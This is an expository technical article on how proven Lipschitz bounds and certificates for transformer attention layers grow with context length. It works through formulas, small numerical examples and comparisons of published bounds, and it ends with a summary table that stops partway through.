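# How certificates for attention grow with context length

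## What is an attention certificate, and in what two ways can it grow?

An attention certificate is a proven upper limit on how much an attention layer's output can change when its input changes. Attention layers combine information from different parts of a text in a transformer, the neural network design behind current language models. The text is split into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and the network represents each token as a vector of $d$ numbers. The context length $n$ is the number of tokens an attention layer processes at once.

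Certificates matter because small, carefully chosen changes to an input can redirect what a model computes. Testing checks only some of these changes, while a certificate covers every change in a stated set. As the context length $n$ grows, the proved limit may become too large to be useful, or the proof may require more computation than the available machines can handle.

### One attention head

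The standard form of attention comes from Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017), in *Attention Is All You Need*. A single attention head multiplies each token vector $x_i$ by three learned matrices and so obtains three new vectors: a query $q_i$, a key $k_i$ and a value $v_i$. Queries and keys determine where an output draws its information from, and values are the information itself. With $d_k$ for the number of entries in a query or key, the head computes

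$$s_{ij}=\frac{q_i\cdot k_j}{\sqrt{d_k}},\qquad a_{ij}=\frac{e^{s_{ij}}}{\sum_l e^{s_{il}}},\qquad y_i=\sum_j a_{ij}\,v_j .$$

$s_{ij}$ is the score, or attention logit, of query $i$ and key $j$. The middle formula is the softmax, which turns the scores of one query into attention weights, which are nonnegative and sum to one. Each output $y_i$ is therefore a weighted average of the values. A full layer runs several heads in parallel and combines their outputs linearly.

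Models that generate text use a causal mask, which lets each token attend only to itself and earlier tokens. The mask sets every forbidden score to $-\infty$, which makes the corresponding weight zero.

In a small example, the three tokens are the numbers $x=(-1,\,1,\,0)$ and all three matrices equal 1, so the score of two tokens is their product. Under the causal mask, the first token attends only to itself, and its output is $-1$. The second token has scores $-1$ and $1$. Since $e^{-1}\approx 0.368$ and $e\approx 2.718$, its weights are 0.119 and 0.881, and its output is $0.881-0.119=0.762$. The third token is zero, so its scores are all zero, its weights are all one third, and its output is the average of the three tokens, 0. Without the mask, the first token would also attend to the two later ones, and its output would be $-0.575$ instead of $-1$.

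### How far can the output move?

Moving the third token from 0 to 0.1 moves its output from 0 to 0.0998, almost the same distance. If the first two tokens are instead at $-10$ and $10$, the same move changes the output from 0 to 5.76, more than fifty times the change in the input.

The Lipschitz constant records the worst such ratio. For a layer $f$ and a set $\mathcal X$ of input sequences it is

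$$\mathrm{Lip}(f)=\sup_{X\neq Y\in\mathcal X}\frac{\|f(X)-f(Y)\|}{\|X-Y\|} .$$

The definition needs a norm, a way to measure a change to a whole sequence, and two are common. The Frobenius norm over tokens is the square root of the sum of the token vectors' squared lengths. The max-over-tokens norm is the length of the longest token vector. If one token moves by a distance $\delta$, the change has size $\delta$ in both norms. If all $n$ tokens move by $\delta$, the change has size $\sqrt n\,\delta$ in the Frobenius norm but still $\delta$ in the max-over-tokens norm, so a Lipschitz constant is hard to interpret without knowing which norm it uses.

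For very small changes around one input, the layer is nearly linear, and its Jacobian, the matrix of partial derivatives of every output coordinate with respect to every input coordinate, describes how the output changes. The norm of the Jacobian, the largest factor by which it stretches a vector, is the local Lipschitz constant at that input. At $(-1,1,0)$ the Jacobian is a 3×3 matrix, and its norm is 1.57 when the Frobenius norm measures both input and output changes. Some tiny joint move of the three tokens therefore shifts the outputs 1.57 times as far, while moving only the third token gives a factor of 1. On any convex set, such as a ball, the Lipschitz constant is the supremum of the local constants.

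The value can rise past 5.76 without limit. *The Lipschitz Constant of Self-Attention* (Kim, Papamakarios and Mnih, 2021) proves that dot-product attention has no finite Lipschitz constant when tokens may be arbitrarily large. Its argument uses the same configuration as the example. A token at zero attends to all tokens equally, and the derivative of its output with respect to its own value includes the variance of the tokens. With the other two tokens at $\pm1$, this variance is 2/3 and the derivative is 1. With them at $\pm10$, the derivative is 67, and it keeps growing without limit as they move further apart.

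A finite bound therefore needs inputs from a bounded set. *Memory Limitations of Prompt Tuning in Transformers* (2025) notes that all existing upper bounds have this restriction. *A Nonlinear Singular Value Theory for Neural Networks* (2026) shows that self-attention, with or without a mask, has a finite constant when the length is fixed and the tokens come from a closed and bounded set.

Transformers supply the bounded set because they normalize token vectors. The usual method, LayerNorm, subtracts the mean of a vector's entries, divides by their standard deviation, then applies a learned scale and shift. Before the scale and shift, the result has length $\sqrt d$, apart from the effect of a small constant that prevents division by zero. For GPT-2 small, a 2019 language model with $d=768$, this length is about 27.7. A simpler variant, RMSNorm, skips the subtraction and fixes the length directly.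 Castin, Ablin and Peyré (2024), in *How Smooth Is Attention?*, point out that attention receives normalized vectors whether the architecture normalizes before the attention layer or after the preceding layer. Its inputs therefore lie in a ball whose radius $R$ depends only on the normalization's parameters, not on $n$.

This is enough for changes made after normalization, but normalization can magnify changes made before it. Kim and colleagues derived a bound on the Lipschitz constant of LayerNorm, measuring a vector by its largest entry. The bound is proportional to $1/\sqrt\epsilon$, where $\epsilon$ is the small constant just mentioned. With $\epsilon=10^{-5}$, $d=768$ and a scale of 1, it is about 243,000. They call the bound loose, but a proof that multiplies the attention bound by it still includes the whole factor.

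### Certificates and their gaps

*Conic Certification of Transformer Attention* (Ataei, 2026) defines a certificate for one attention head. For a fixed head, a fixed set of admissible inputs and a fixed direction along which to read the output, $p^\star$ is the largest reading that any admissible input produces. A certificate is a number $r\ge p^\star$ that comes from a procedure valid for every instance, and its gap is $r-p^\star$. A proved upper bound on a Lipschitz constant is a certificate in the same sense, except that it bounds the ratio of output change to input change.

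In the three-token example, hold the first two tokens at $-1$ and $1$ and let the third vary between $-0.1$ and $0.1$. The largest output of the third token is 0.0998. One certificate comes for free: no value exceeds 1 and the output is an average of values, so the output is at most 1. The gap is 0.90. A little algebra does better. With the third token at $\delta$, its output is

$$\frac{2\sinh\delta+\delta e^{\delta^2}}{2\cosh\delta+e^{\delta^2}},$$

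and for $\delta\ge0$ this is at most $\delta$, because $\tanh\delta\le\delta$. So 0.1 is also a certificate, with a gap of about 0.0002. Both statements are true, and only the second is informative. With real models nobody knows $p^\star$ in advance, and this is Ataei's complaint about existing verifiers: without a guarantee on the gap, a large number may mean a fragile model or merely a weak proof.

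### From a slope limit to a matrix inequality

Many of the tightest certificates come from semidefinite programs. Vandenberghe and Boyd (1996), in *Semidefinite Programming*, define such a program (SDP) as the minimization of a linear function under the constraint that an affine combination of symmetric matrices is positive semidefinite, meaning that it has no negative eigenvalue. The constraint on its own is a linear matrix inequality (LMI), a tool with a long history in control theory, which Boyd, El Ghaoui and colleagues (1993), in *Linear Matrix Inequalities in System and Control Theory*, survey. A 2×2 example is

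$$\text{minimize } x+y\quad\text{subject to}\quad \begin{pmatrix}x&1\\1&y\end{pmatrix}\succeq 0 .$$

A symmetric 2×2 matrix has no negative eigenvalue exactly when its diagonal entries and its determinant are all nonnegative. Here that means $x,y\ge0$ and $xy\ge1$, so the smallest possible value of $x+y$ is 2, at $x=y=1$. The matrix entries are linear in $x$ and $y$, but the region of allowed values has a curved edge. The region is still convex, so any local minimum a solver finds is also the global minimum.

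LMIs are useful for certificates because a matrix $M$ has no negative eigenvalue exactly when $v^\top Mv\ge0$ for every vector $v$, so one matrix condition replaces a quadratic inequality over infinitely many vectors. *Efficient and Accurate Estimation of Lipschitz Constants for Deep Neural Networks* (Fazlyab, Robey and colleagues, 2019) bases its method, LipSDP, on this fact. A single neuron is enough to show how it works.

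Take $y=3\tanh(2x)$ and two inputs that differ by $u$. Let $p$ be the resulting difference between the two values of $\tanh$. The slope of $\tanh$ lies between 0 and 1, so $p$ lies between 0 and $2u$, which is the same as

$$p\,(2u-p)\ge 0 .$$

This is a quadratic constraint: an inequality that the nonlinearity satisfies for every pair of inputs. The outputs differ by $3p$, and the claim to prove is that they move at most $L$ times as far as the inputs, or $9p^2\le L^2u^2$. It is enough to find a number $\lambda\ge0$ with

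$$L^2u^2-9p^2\;\ge\;2\lambda\,p\,(2u-p)\quad\text{for all } u \text{ and } p,$$

since the right side is nonnegative for every pair $(u,p)$ that $\tanh$ can produce. The number $\lambda$ is the multiplier, the weight with which the proof uses the constraint. Collecting terms turns the condition into an LMI:

$$\begin{pmatrix}L^2&-2\lambda\\-2\lambda&2\lambda-9\end{pmatrix}\succeq0 .$$

The matrix is affine in $L^2$ and $\lambda$, so finding the smallest $L^2$ is an SDP. With $\lambda=6$, the determinant condition gives $L^2\ge48$, or $L\ge6.93$, which is valid but loose. The best choice, $\lambda=9$, gives $L=6$. This is the true constant, because the function's steepest slope is $3\cdot2=6$, at $x=0$.

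A network with many neurons can have many multipliers. Fazlyab and colleagues describe versions of LipSDP that range from one multiplier per layer to one for every pair of neurons. Versions with more multipliers give tighter bounds but take more computation to solve, and the researchers consider the pairwise version impractical for large networks.

Attention fits this scheme only in part. The softmax obeys a quadratic constraint of the same kind, as Fazlyab and colleagues observe. The score is the obstacle, since it multiplies a query by a key and both may vary. The usual remedy is a moment matrix, which introduces a new variable for every product of two unknowns, so that quadratic expressions become linear. For a single unknown $u$, with $U$ standing for $u^2$, the moment matrix is

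$$\begin{pmatrix}1&u\\u&U\end{pmatrix}\succeq0,$$

and the condition means $U\ge u^2$. The truth is $U=u^2$, so the program searches a larger set than it should. The maximum it finds can only be too high, which keeps the certificate valid and also opens a gap.

### Growth of the number, growth of the work

A certified number is the true worst case plus the gap, so it can rise with $n$ because the layer becomes more sensitive or because the proof becomes looser. The true sensitivity does not rise at some inputs. Castin and colleagues give the example of a sequence of identical tokens, where the local Lipschitz constant is 1 at any length if the value matrix is the identity. An SDP written for that input would still gain variables with every added token.

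The computation needed to obtain a certificate can also grow with context length, and either kind of growth can occur without the other. Castin and colleagues' general upper bound is a closed formula in the norms of two weight matrices, the radius $R$ and $n$. Evaluating it takes the same arithmetic for a million tokens as for ten, but the result grows like $\sqrt n$. *Training Transformers with Enforced Lipschitz Constants* (2025) gives another closed formula, $\max(1,\|v\|\max(\|q\|,\|k\|))$, in the norm used there. This formula takes equally little arithmetic and does not contain $n$.

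Ataei built a fast certificate and a slow one for the same heads. The fast one sorts the keys and greedily shifts attention weight towards those with the largest values. Once the ranges of the scores and values are known, it handles a million keys in 1.4 seconds, and the proved limit on its gap does not depend explicitly on $n$. The slow one solves an SDP over a moment matrix. On GPT-2 small, the median solve took 22 seconds when the head attended to 5 tokens, 115 seconds at 9 and 382 seconds at 13. The slow one is more accurate. For changes of 0.1% of each token's length, with 5 tokens in view, the fast certificate overshot by a median of about 20% of the output's whole range of motion, and the one that uses the SDP by less than 1%.

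The two problems call for different remedies. A faster solver doesn't lower a worst case that truly rises with $n$, and a layer with a small Lipschitz constant can still need a huge program to prove a tight bound. The computation can also become harder as the dimension of the vectors grows, even at a fixed context length. Ataei proved that computing the exact worst case of a head is NP-hard (no known method solves every instance in reasonable time) with only two tokens, when both vary in boxes and one of them supplies the query.

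## How fast can attention's Lipschitz constant grow with the number of tokens?

For tokens in a ball of fixed radius, the Lipschitz constant of standard attention in the Frobenius norm can grow like $\sqrt n$, where $n$ is the number of tokens, but no faster. Past a certain context length, extra tokens can no longer raise the constant by much. That length is exponential in the size of the attention scores, and for trained models it is longer than any context a computer could hold.

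### One token that every query reads

Suppose all $n$ queries put their whole attention weight on token 1. Every output then equals $Vx_1$, where $V$ is the value matrix. If token 1 moves by $\delta$ while the weights stay as they are, all $n$ outputs move by $V\delta$. The input change has Frobenius norm $\|\delta\|$ and the output change has norm $\sqrt n\,\|V\delta\|$, so the ratio is

$$\sqrt n\;\frac{\|V\delta\|}{\|\delta\|}.$$

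With 10,000 tokens and the identity as the value matrix, the ratio is 100. The ratio grows because one change to the input changes $n$ outputs at once, although no single output is more sensitive than it would be in a short text.

The same fact has a matrix form. Let $P$ be the $n\times n$ matrix of attention weights $a_{ij}$, with one row per query. Each row is nonnegative and sums to one, which makes $P$ row-stochastic. With the weights held fixed, the layer can stretch a change by at most $\|P\|\,\|V\|$, where $\|\cdot\|$ is the spectral norm, the same norm as for the Jacobian. In the example,

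$$P=\begin{pmatrix}1&0&\cdots&0\\1&0&\cdots&0\\\vdots&\vdots&&\vdots\\1&0&\cdots&0\end{pmatrix},\qquad \|P\|=\sqrt n .$$

The norm of a row-stochastic matrix $P$ is at most $\sqrt{n}$, because the squares of its entries sum to at most $n$. Many such matrices have a much smaller norm. For example, $\|P\|=1$ if every query spreads its attention evenly over all tokens or if every token attends only to itself.

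The column sums of $P$ distinguish these cases. The sum of column $j$ is the total attention that token $j$ receives from all queries. The column sums always average 1, because each of the $n$ queries has a total weight of 1 spread over $n$ tokens. If $c$ is the largest column sum, then $\|P\|\le\sqrt c$. If a tenth of the queries attend only to the same token, $\|P\|$ grows at least as fast as $\sqrt{n/10}$, which is about 32 at 10,000 tokens.

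Trained transformers do show concentrated attention. *Pay Attention to Attention Distribution* (Yudin, Kudriashov et al., 2025) cites earlier findings of attention sinks, tokens that receive an excessive share of the attention.

### Three ways in which a moving token changes an output

The weights move too, because they depend on the tokens. Write $Q$ and $K$ for the query and key matrices and set $A=K^\top Q/\sqrt{d_k}$, so that the score of query $i$ and key $j$ is $x_i^\top A^\top x_j$. Let $m_i=\sum_j a_{ij}x_j$ be the average of the tokens as query $i$ weights them. If the tokens move by small amounts $\epsilon_1,\dots,\epsilon_n$, output $i$ moves by

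$$V\Big[\underbrace{\sum_j a_{ij}\,\epsilon_j}_{\text{values}}+\underbrace{\sum_j a_{ij}(x_j-m_i)\,x_i^\top A^\top\epsilon_j}_{\text{keys}}+\underbrace{\sum_j a_{ij}(x_j-m_i)\,x_j^\top A\,\epsilon_i}_{\text{query}}\Big].$$

The values term is the effect of moving the tokens with the attention weights held fixed. The keys term arises because moving a token changes its attention weight from query $i$. The query term arises because moving token $i$ changes query $i$, and therefore the attention weights computed from it.

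The query term contains the covariance matrix of the tokens, weighted by the attention of query $i$. This covariance is why dot-product attention has no finite Lipschitz constant on unbounded inputs, which Kim and colleagues prove for every $p$-norm. They also show that adding biases to queries and keys does not help in general, because some other token then has a query of exactly zero and plays the same role as the token at zero does without biases.

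This divergence comes from the size of the tokens, not their number. With half of the tokens at $R$ and half at $-R$, the variance is $R^2$ for both ten tokens and a million. When all tokens lie in a ball of radius $R$, their covariance matrix has norm at most $R^2$ at any context length. Growth with $n$ must come from the values and keys terms, where a single $\epsilon_j$ appears in all $n$ outputs.

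### The upper bound and its proof

Castin and colleagues bound the three terms separately. For tokens in a ball of radius $R$, their theorem for attention without a mask is

$$\mathrm{Lip}\;\le\;\sqrt3\,\|V\|\,\big(\|A\|^2R^4(4n+1)+n\big)^{1/2}.$$

The product $\|A\|R^2$ recurs below, so we call it $\kappa$. No score can exceed $\kappa$ in absolute value, so $\kappa$ limits how much more weight a head can give one token than another.

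The proof takes a change of total Frobenius norm 1 and asks how far each term can carry the outputs.

- **Values.** Each output moves by a weighted average of the $\epsilon_j$, which has length at most 1. Over $n$ outputs, the squares sum to at most $n$.
- **Keys.** The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality splits this term into the spread of the tokens around $m_i$, which is at most $R$, and the root of $\sum_j a_{ij}\|\epsilon_j\|^2$, which is at most 1. The squares sum to at most $\kappa^2n$.
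- **Query.** Output $i$ moves by at most $\kappa\|\epsilon_i\|$. The squares sum to at most $\kappa^2$, with no factor $n$, because each $\epsilon_i$ appears in this role only once.

The inequality $(a+b+c)^2\le3(a^2+b^2+c^2)$ combines the terms and produces the factor $\sqrt3$. These steps give $n+1$ where the printed theorem has $4n+1$, so the theorem is valid but looser than its own proof by almost a factor of two when $\kappa$ is large. For attention with a causal mask, Castin and colleagues follow the same steps and print the tighter version:

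$$\mathrm{Lip}\;\le\;\sqrt3\,\|V\|\,\big(\|A\|^2R^4(n+1)+n\big)^{1/2}.$$

The proof contains more information than either formula. In the values and keys terms, the factor $n$ enters only as a limit on the largest column sum $c$. Keeping $c$, and adding the three terms with the triangle inequality, gives for the local Lipschitz constant at any input

$$\|D_Xf\|\;\le\;\|V\|\,\big((1+\kappa)\sqrt c+\kappa\big). \tag{1}$$

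Here $D_Xf$ is the Jacobian at the input $X$. A layer therefore cannot become more sensitive with length unless some token receives attention from more and more queries. In the three-token example $(-1,1,0)$ with a causal mask, $\kappa=1$ and the largest column sum is 1.45, so inequality (1) gives a bound of 3.41. The masked formula gives 4.58, and the true local constant is 1.57.

Neither biases nor multiple heads change the rate. Castin and colleagues prove a bound for attention with biases that still grows like $\sqrt n$. They note that the key bias has no effect on the output because it adds the same amount to all of a query's scores, which the softmax cancels. For a layer with several heads, the constant is at most the sum of the heads' constants, each multiplied by the norm of that head's output matrix.

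### Inputs that reach the rate

An upper bound of order $\sqrt n$ does not show that attention is ever that sensitive, but Castin and colleagues construct an input where it is, for a head whose value matrix is the identity.

Suppose $A$ has a negative eigenvalue $-g$ with unit eigenvector $u$. Put token 1 at $Ru$ and all other tokens at $-Ru$. Each of the others then has a score of $gR^2$ with token 1 and of $-gR^2$ with every token on its own side, itself included. The weight that it gives to token 1 is

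$$w=\frac{1}{1+(n-1)e^{-2gR^2}} .$$

The $n-1$ competitors together weigh little as long as the exponential outweighs their number. If token 1 now moves along $u$ by a small distance $\delta$, each of the other outputs moves by

$$w\,\big(1+2(1-w)\,gR^2\big)\,\delta\;\ge\;w\,\delta .$$

There are $n-1$ such outputs, so the Lipschitz constant is at least $w\sqrt{n-1}$. With $gR^2=5$ and 101 tokens, $w$ is 0.995 and the constant is at least 9.95.

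For a positive eigenvalue the construction puts token 1 at $Ru$ and the others at $\tfrac12Ru$. The longer token wins the attention of the shorter ones, by a smaller margin in the scores. To cover both signs, Castin and colleagues define $\gamma$ as the larger of two numbers: the most negative real eigenvalue of $A$ with its sign reversed, and one eighth of the largest real eigenvalue. Their lower bound is

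$$\mathrm{Lip}\;\ge\;\frac{\sqrt{n-1}}{1+(n-1)e^{-2R^2\gamma}},$$

which is at least $\tfrac12\sqrt{n-1}$ whenever $n\le1+e^{2R^2\gamma}$.

This range covers all practical context lengths. Castin and colleagues find values of $R^2\gamma$ between roughly 100 and 1,000 in pretrained GPT-2 and in BERT, an encoder model from 2018. Even at 100, the range extends to $e^{200}$, or about $7\times10^{86}$ tokens. *Memory Limitations of Prompt Tuning in Transformers* later relies on the result, restating both the $\sqrt n$ bound and the range.

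The same lower bound holds under a causal mask. Every later token can still attend to token 1, and each of them attends to fewer tokens in total, so its weight on token 1 is at least as large as without the mask. But only $n-k+1$ queries can attend to token $k$, so a token near the end of a text can affect few outputs, however much attention it receives.

The construction for positive eigenvalues needs one token of full length and others of half that length in the same direction. A layer after RMSNorm never receives such an input, because RMSNorm's learned scale can be absorbed into the weight matrices, which leaves tokens of equal length. The construction for negative eigenvalues uses two opposite tokens of equal length, so RMSNorm does not rule it out. Both constructions are worst cases, and on ordinary text Castin and colleagues measured slower growth, close to $n^{1/4}$.

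### Very long token vectors

The upper bound grows with $R^2$ as well as with $\sqrt n$, and Kim's example shows that growth with $R^2$ does occur. Castin and colleagues show that such growth is exceptional when all $n$ tokens of a fixed sequence are multiplied by $R$. For almost every sequence, as $R$ goes to infinity, the local Lipschitz constant ends up at or below $\|V\|\sqrt n$, which does not depend on $R$.

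This happens because large scores make the softmax put nearly all its weight on one token. Multiplying the tokens by $R$ multiplies the scores by $R^2$. If query $i$ has a single best match $m(i)$, its weight on that token approaches 1 exponentially fast. The key and query terms carry a factor of $R^2$, but they also shrink with the weight left on other tokens, which is exponentially small, so they vanish. Only the value term remains, and output $i$ moves by $V\epsilon_{m(i)}$. The layer's constant is then $\|V\|$ times the square root of the number of queries that share the most common match. If a fixed fraction of all queries share it, the constant grows on the order of $\sqrt n$, by the same mechanism as the full column.

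The exceptions are sequences with a tie for the best match, such as Kim's example, in which a token at zero has a score of zero with every token. Ties have probability zero for randomly drawn tokens, but a worst-case bound must cover them and nearby sequences, where the constant is still large at any finite $R$. The theorem therefore describes typical sequences of vectors with very large norms and does not lower the certificate for a whole ball. Castin and colleagues add that it oversimplifies trained attention, in which most queries attend to several tokens rather than just one.

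### A bound without the context length

For a fixed radius, the $\sqrt n$ formula goes to infinity with $n$, while the lower bound above eventually falls. Another bound settles what happens at extreme lengths. It uses the mean-field limit, in which a sequence becomes a probability distribution over token vectors. This is possible because attention without a mask ignores the order of the tokens: a sequence carries the same information as the distribution that puts mass $1/n$ on each of its tokens. A head then moves the mass at $x$ to

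$$\Gamma_\mu(x)=\frac{\int e^{x^\top A^\top y}\,Vy\,d\mu(y)}{\int e^{x^\top A^\top y}\,d\mu(y)},$$

where $\mu$ is the distribution. This is the formula for an attention output with integrals in place of sums, and $n$ no longer appears in it.

To speak of a Lipschitz constant one needs a distance between distributions. Castin and colleagues use the 2-Wasserstein distance, the smallest root-mean-square distance that the mass must travel to turn one distribution into the other. For two nearby sequences of equal length this is the Frobenius distance divided by $\sqrt n$. The division affects input and output alike, so the ratio stays the same, and a bound for distributions is also a bound for sequences of every length. From computations by Geshkovski and colleagues (2023) they obtain

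$$\mathrm{Lip}\;\le\;\|V\|\,(1+3\|A\|R^2)\,e^{2\|A\|R^2}.$$

The exponential arises because all scores lie between $-\kappa$ and $\kappa$. The numbers $e^{s_{ij}}$ therefore differ by a factor of at most $e^{2\kappa}$, so no attention weight can exceed $e^{2\kappa}/n$. As the number of tokens $n$ grows, a head with bounded scores gradually loses the ability to concentrate its attention on any one token.

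#### Where the two bounds cross

For $\|V\|=1$ and $\kappa=1$, the printed $\sqrt n$ bound is $\sqrt{3(5n+1)}$ and the mean-field bound is $4e^2\approx29.56$. The $\sqrt n$ bound overtakes the mean-field bound between 58 and 59 tokens, then reaches 122 at 1,000 tokens and 3,873 at a million. The mean-field bound stays the same, so a head with scores this small would have a useful guarantee at any length.

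With $\kappa=100$, the mean-field bound is $301\,e^{200}$, or about $2\times10^{89}$. The $\sqrt n$ bound is about 346,000 at a million tokens and would exceed the mean-field bound only beyond about $4\times10^{173}$ tokens. Trained models have $\kappa$ at least this large, because $\|A\|$ is at least $\gamma$, so $\kappa$ is at least $R^2\gamma$, which has been measured at 100 to 1,000. The mean-field bound holds for these models at any length, but it is too large to be useful.

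The figure of 58 tokens depends on the constants in the two formulas. With $n+1$ in place of $4n+1$, the crossing moves to 145 tokens. Neither number tells where the layer itself stops becoming more sensitive, but inequality (1) does. Since no weight exceeds $e^{2\kappa}/n$, no column of $n$ weights can sum to more than $e^{2\kappa}$. The largest column sum is thus at most the smaller of $n$ and $e^{2\kappa}$, which gives

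$$\mathrm{Lip}\;\le\;\|V\|\,\Big((1+\kappa)\,\min\!\big(\sqrt n,\;e^{\kappa}\big)+\kappa\Big).$$

For $\|V\|=\kappa=1$ this never exceeds 6.44, and it stops growing at 8 tokens.

Little room remains below this bound. At $n=1+e^{2R^2\gamma}$, the point where the competitors together weigh as much as token 1, the construction of Castin and colleagues gives a Lipschitz constant of at least

$$\tfrac12\,(1+\gamma R^2)\,e^{\gamma R^2}.$$

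If the most negative eigenvalue of $A$ has absolute value equal to the norm of $A$, then $\gamma R^2=\kappa$, and the upper and lower values differ by a factor of less than 2.5. For such a head, the worst-case Lipschitz constant grows like $\sqrt n$ until about $e^{2\kappa}$ tokens and then levels off. It can stay at that level for longer inputs if a group of tokens, in the same proportion to the rest, replaces token 1 and moves together.

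#### The same bound under a causal mask

Castin and colleagues also give the mean-field formula for masked attention, where it is slightly too small. When $A$ is close to zero, the formula gives approximately $\|V\|$, which is 1 if $V$ is the identity. With two tokens, such a head returns approximately $x_1$ and $\tfrac12(x_1+x_2)$, and this map has norm 1.14.

With the mask, there is still a bound independent of $n$. Query $i$ now attends to $i$ tokens, and no weight in its row exceeds $e^{2\kappa}/i$. Each entry of $P$ is therefore at most $e^{2\kappa}$ times the corresponding entry of the matrix that computes running averages. Hardy's classical inequality bounds the norm of that matrix by 2 at every length, so $\|P\| \le 2e^{2\kappa}$. Substituting this into the three terms gives $\|V\|\big(2(1+2\kappa)e^{2\kappa}+\kappa\big)$, about twice the bound without the mask.

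### Distances in place of dot products

All bounds so far need a ball. Kim and colleagues removed this condition by changing the layer. Their L2 attention computes the score from the distance between query and key,

$$s_{ij}=-\frac{\|q_i-k_j\|^2}{\sqrt{d_k}},$$

uses one and the same matrix for queries and keys, and multiplies the output of each head by an additional matrix built from it. For this layer they prove a finite Lipschitz constant on all inputs. It is of order $\log n$ when the largest single entry measures a change, and of order $\sqrt n\log n$ in the Frobenius norm.

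The logarithm comes from a competition between distance and number. The dangerous quantity is again the covariance of the tokens that a query reads, and it is at most the weighted mean of their squared distances from the query's own token. A distant token contributes a large square but receives an exponentially small weight, so distance matters only if many tokens share it. Kim and colleagues find the worst case exactly. In suitable units, all other tokens sit at one common distance $z$ with $z^2=1+t$, where $t$ solves

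$$t\,e^{t+1}=n-1,$$

and the weighted mean is then $t$. For 1,000 tokens $t$ is about 4.4 and for a million about 10.5. This limits how far each output can move. The Frobenius norm adds the squares of $n$ outputs, which accounts for the additional $\sqrt n$.

Sharing the matrix between queries and keys is essential. With different matrices, one can place the other tokens so that all keys are equally far from a given query. The weights are then uniform even as the distances grow without limit, so attention has no finite Lipschitz constant, as with dot-product attention.

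To test whether the Lipschitz constant actually grows logarithmically, Kim and colleagues numerically searched for inputs that maximize the norm of the Jacobian. They used one head and one-dimensional tokens, varied $n$ from 100 to 1,000 and started each search from 50 random points. The largest norms they found grew with $\log n$ at almost the same slope as the upper bound, but were lower. This supports the logarithmic rate for the largest-entry norm. For the Frobenius norm, the theorem gives $\sqrt n\log n$ only as an upper bound. The full column described at the beginning cannot occur in this layer, because every token has zero distance to itself and therefore attends to itself at least as strongly as to any other token.

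L2 attention is therefore Lipschitz even when tokens are unbounded, but its Lipschitz bound still grows with the number of tokens. Its Frobenius bound grows slightly faster than that of dot-product attention with tokens restricted to a ball.

*A Mathematical Theory of Attention* (Vuckovic, Baratin and Tachet des Combes, 2020) reached related results at about the same time. It treats attention as a map between distributions and measures change with the 1-Wasserstein distance, the average distance mass must move to turn one distribution into the other. On a bounded domain, its bound contains no $n$, but it does contain the diameter of the domain and the ratio of the steepest slope of $e^{s}$ to its smallest value. For dot-product scores, that ratio brings back the factor $e^{2\kappa}$. For scores of the form $-\|x-y\|^2$ on unbounded inputs, the bound grows like $\sqrt{\log n}$.

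They present this as an improvement on Kim's $\log n$ dependence on length, perhaps with a worse dependence on the dimension. The two results measure change differently, so neither replaces the other. The Wasserstein approach can compare sequences of different lengths, such as a sentence before and after someone deletes a word, which no bound on a Jacobian can do. The revised version, *On the Regularity of Attention* (2021), notes that converting the estimate to Euclidean distance adds a factor of $\sqrt d$, which is probably avoidable.

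### Bounds that use the actual attention weights

A bound for a whole ball must allow for the worst attention pattern. At a given input the pattern is known, and Yudin and colleagues use it. For one head at input $X$, with the tokens as rows of the matrix $X$, they prove

$$\|D_Xf\|\;\le\;\|V\|\,\Big(\|P\|+2\,\|X\|^2\,\|A\|\,\max_i\|M_i\|\Big),$$

where $M_i$ is the derivative of the softmax for query $i$, a matrix that measures how readily its weights shift. They also limit $\|M_i\|$ by a formula in the two largest weights $p_1\ge p_2$ of the query:

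$$\|M_i\|\;\le\;p_1(1-p_1+p_2).$$

In ViT-L, a vision transformer, this formula overestimated the true norm by 3.5% on average, against 85% for the best earlier estimate.

Three attention patterns show how the two parts of the bound behave.

- If all queries spread their attention evenly, $\|P\|=1$ and $\|M_i\|=1/n$. Since $\|X\|^2$ is at most $nR^2$, the bound is at most $\|V\|(1+2\kappa)$ at any length.
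- If all queries read one token only, $\|M_i\|=0$ and $\|P\|=\sqrt n$. The weights no longer react to small changes, but the values term is at its maximum.
- If each query divides its attention equally between two tokens, $\|M_i\|=\tfrac12$, its largest possible value. When the tokens are nearly parallel and of full length, the second part is then close to $\kappa n$.

The last case makes the bound linear in $n$, which Yudin and colleagues acknowledge is worse than $\sqrt n$. In practice, they found it tighter than all the earlier bounds they compared, in every head and layer of ViT-L, on 5,000 images of 196 tokens each. But a linear bound can be tighter than a $\sqrt n$ bound at 196 tokens and looser at 100,000, so the comparison does not settle which is better for long texts.

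They also derive a bound for the whole ball, $\|V\|\sqrt n\,(1+2\kappa)$, and describe it as a constant-factor improvement on the theorem of Castin and colleagues. It does improve on the theorem's printed formula. With $\|V\|=1$, $\kappa=100$ and 196 tokens, the printed formula gives 4,853 and the new one gives 2,814. But the version with $n+1$, which the original proof already supports, gives 2,431, and inequality (1) with $c=n$ gives 1,514. These differences matter to anyone who needs a specific value, but all four bounds grow at the same rate with the number of tokens.

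Some earlier bounds were far worse. Yudin and colleagues quote one from Specformer, a 2024 method by Hu and colleagues for making vision transformers more robust, that contains the factor $n(n+1)\|X\|_F^2$. For tokens of fixed length, $\|X\|_F^2$ is proportional to $n$, so this bound grows like $n^3$. At 1,000 tokens, $n^3$ is more than ten million times larger than $\sqrt n$, and the entire difference comes from looseness in the proof.

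### The bounds side by side

For standard attention in a ball, no bound from 2025 or 2026 grows more slowly than $\sqrt n$, and the lower bound shows that none can for up to $1+e^{2R^2\gamma}$ tokens. *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (2026), a systematic review, still gives $\sqrt n$ as the tighter of the known bounds, and *A Nonlinear Singular Value Theory for Neural Networks* refers to Castin and colleagues for the sharper constants.

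A newer bound that does not depend on $n$ applies to a different layer, the Sinkhorn attention used in *How to build and train your recurrent-depth model* (2026). This layer repeatedly rescales the weights so that the columns of $P$ sum to one as well as the rows. No token can then receive more total attention than a single query gives out, which removes the cause of the $\sqrt n$ growth. The bound is $(1+2Be^{4B})S_V$, where $S_V$ combines the norms of the heads' value matrices and neither $B$ nor $S_V$ depends on $n$.

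In the table, "Frobenius" means that the bound limits the ratio of Frobenius norms, and a growth of "none" means that $n$ does not appear in the bound.

| Source | Attention | Measure of change | Inputs | Growth with $n$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kim and colleagues | dot-product | any $p$-norm | unbounded | no finite bound |
| Kim and colleagues | L2, shared query and key matrix | largest entry | unbounded | $\log n$ |
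| Kim and colleagues | L2, shared query and key matrix | Frobenius | unbounded | $\sqrt n\,\log n$ |
| Vuckovic and colleagues | general scores | 1-Wasserstein | bounded | none |
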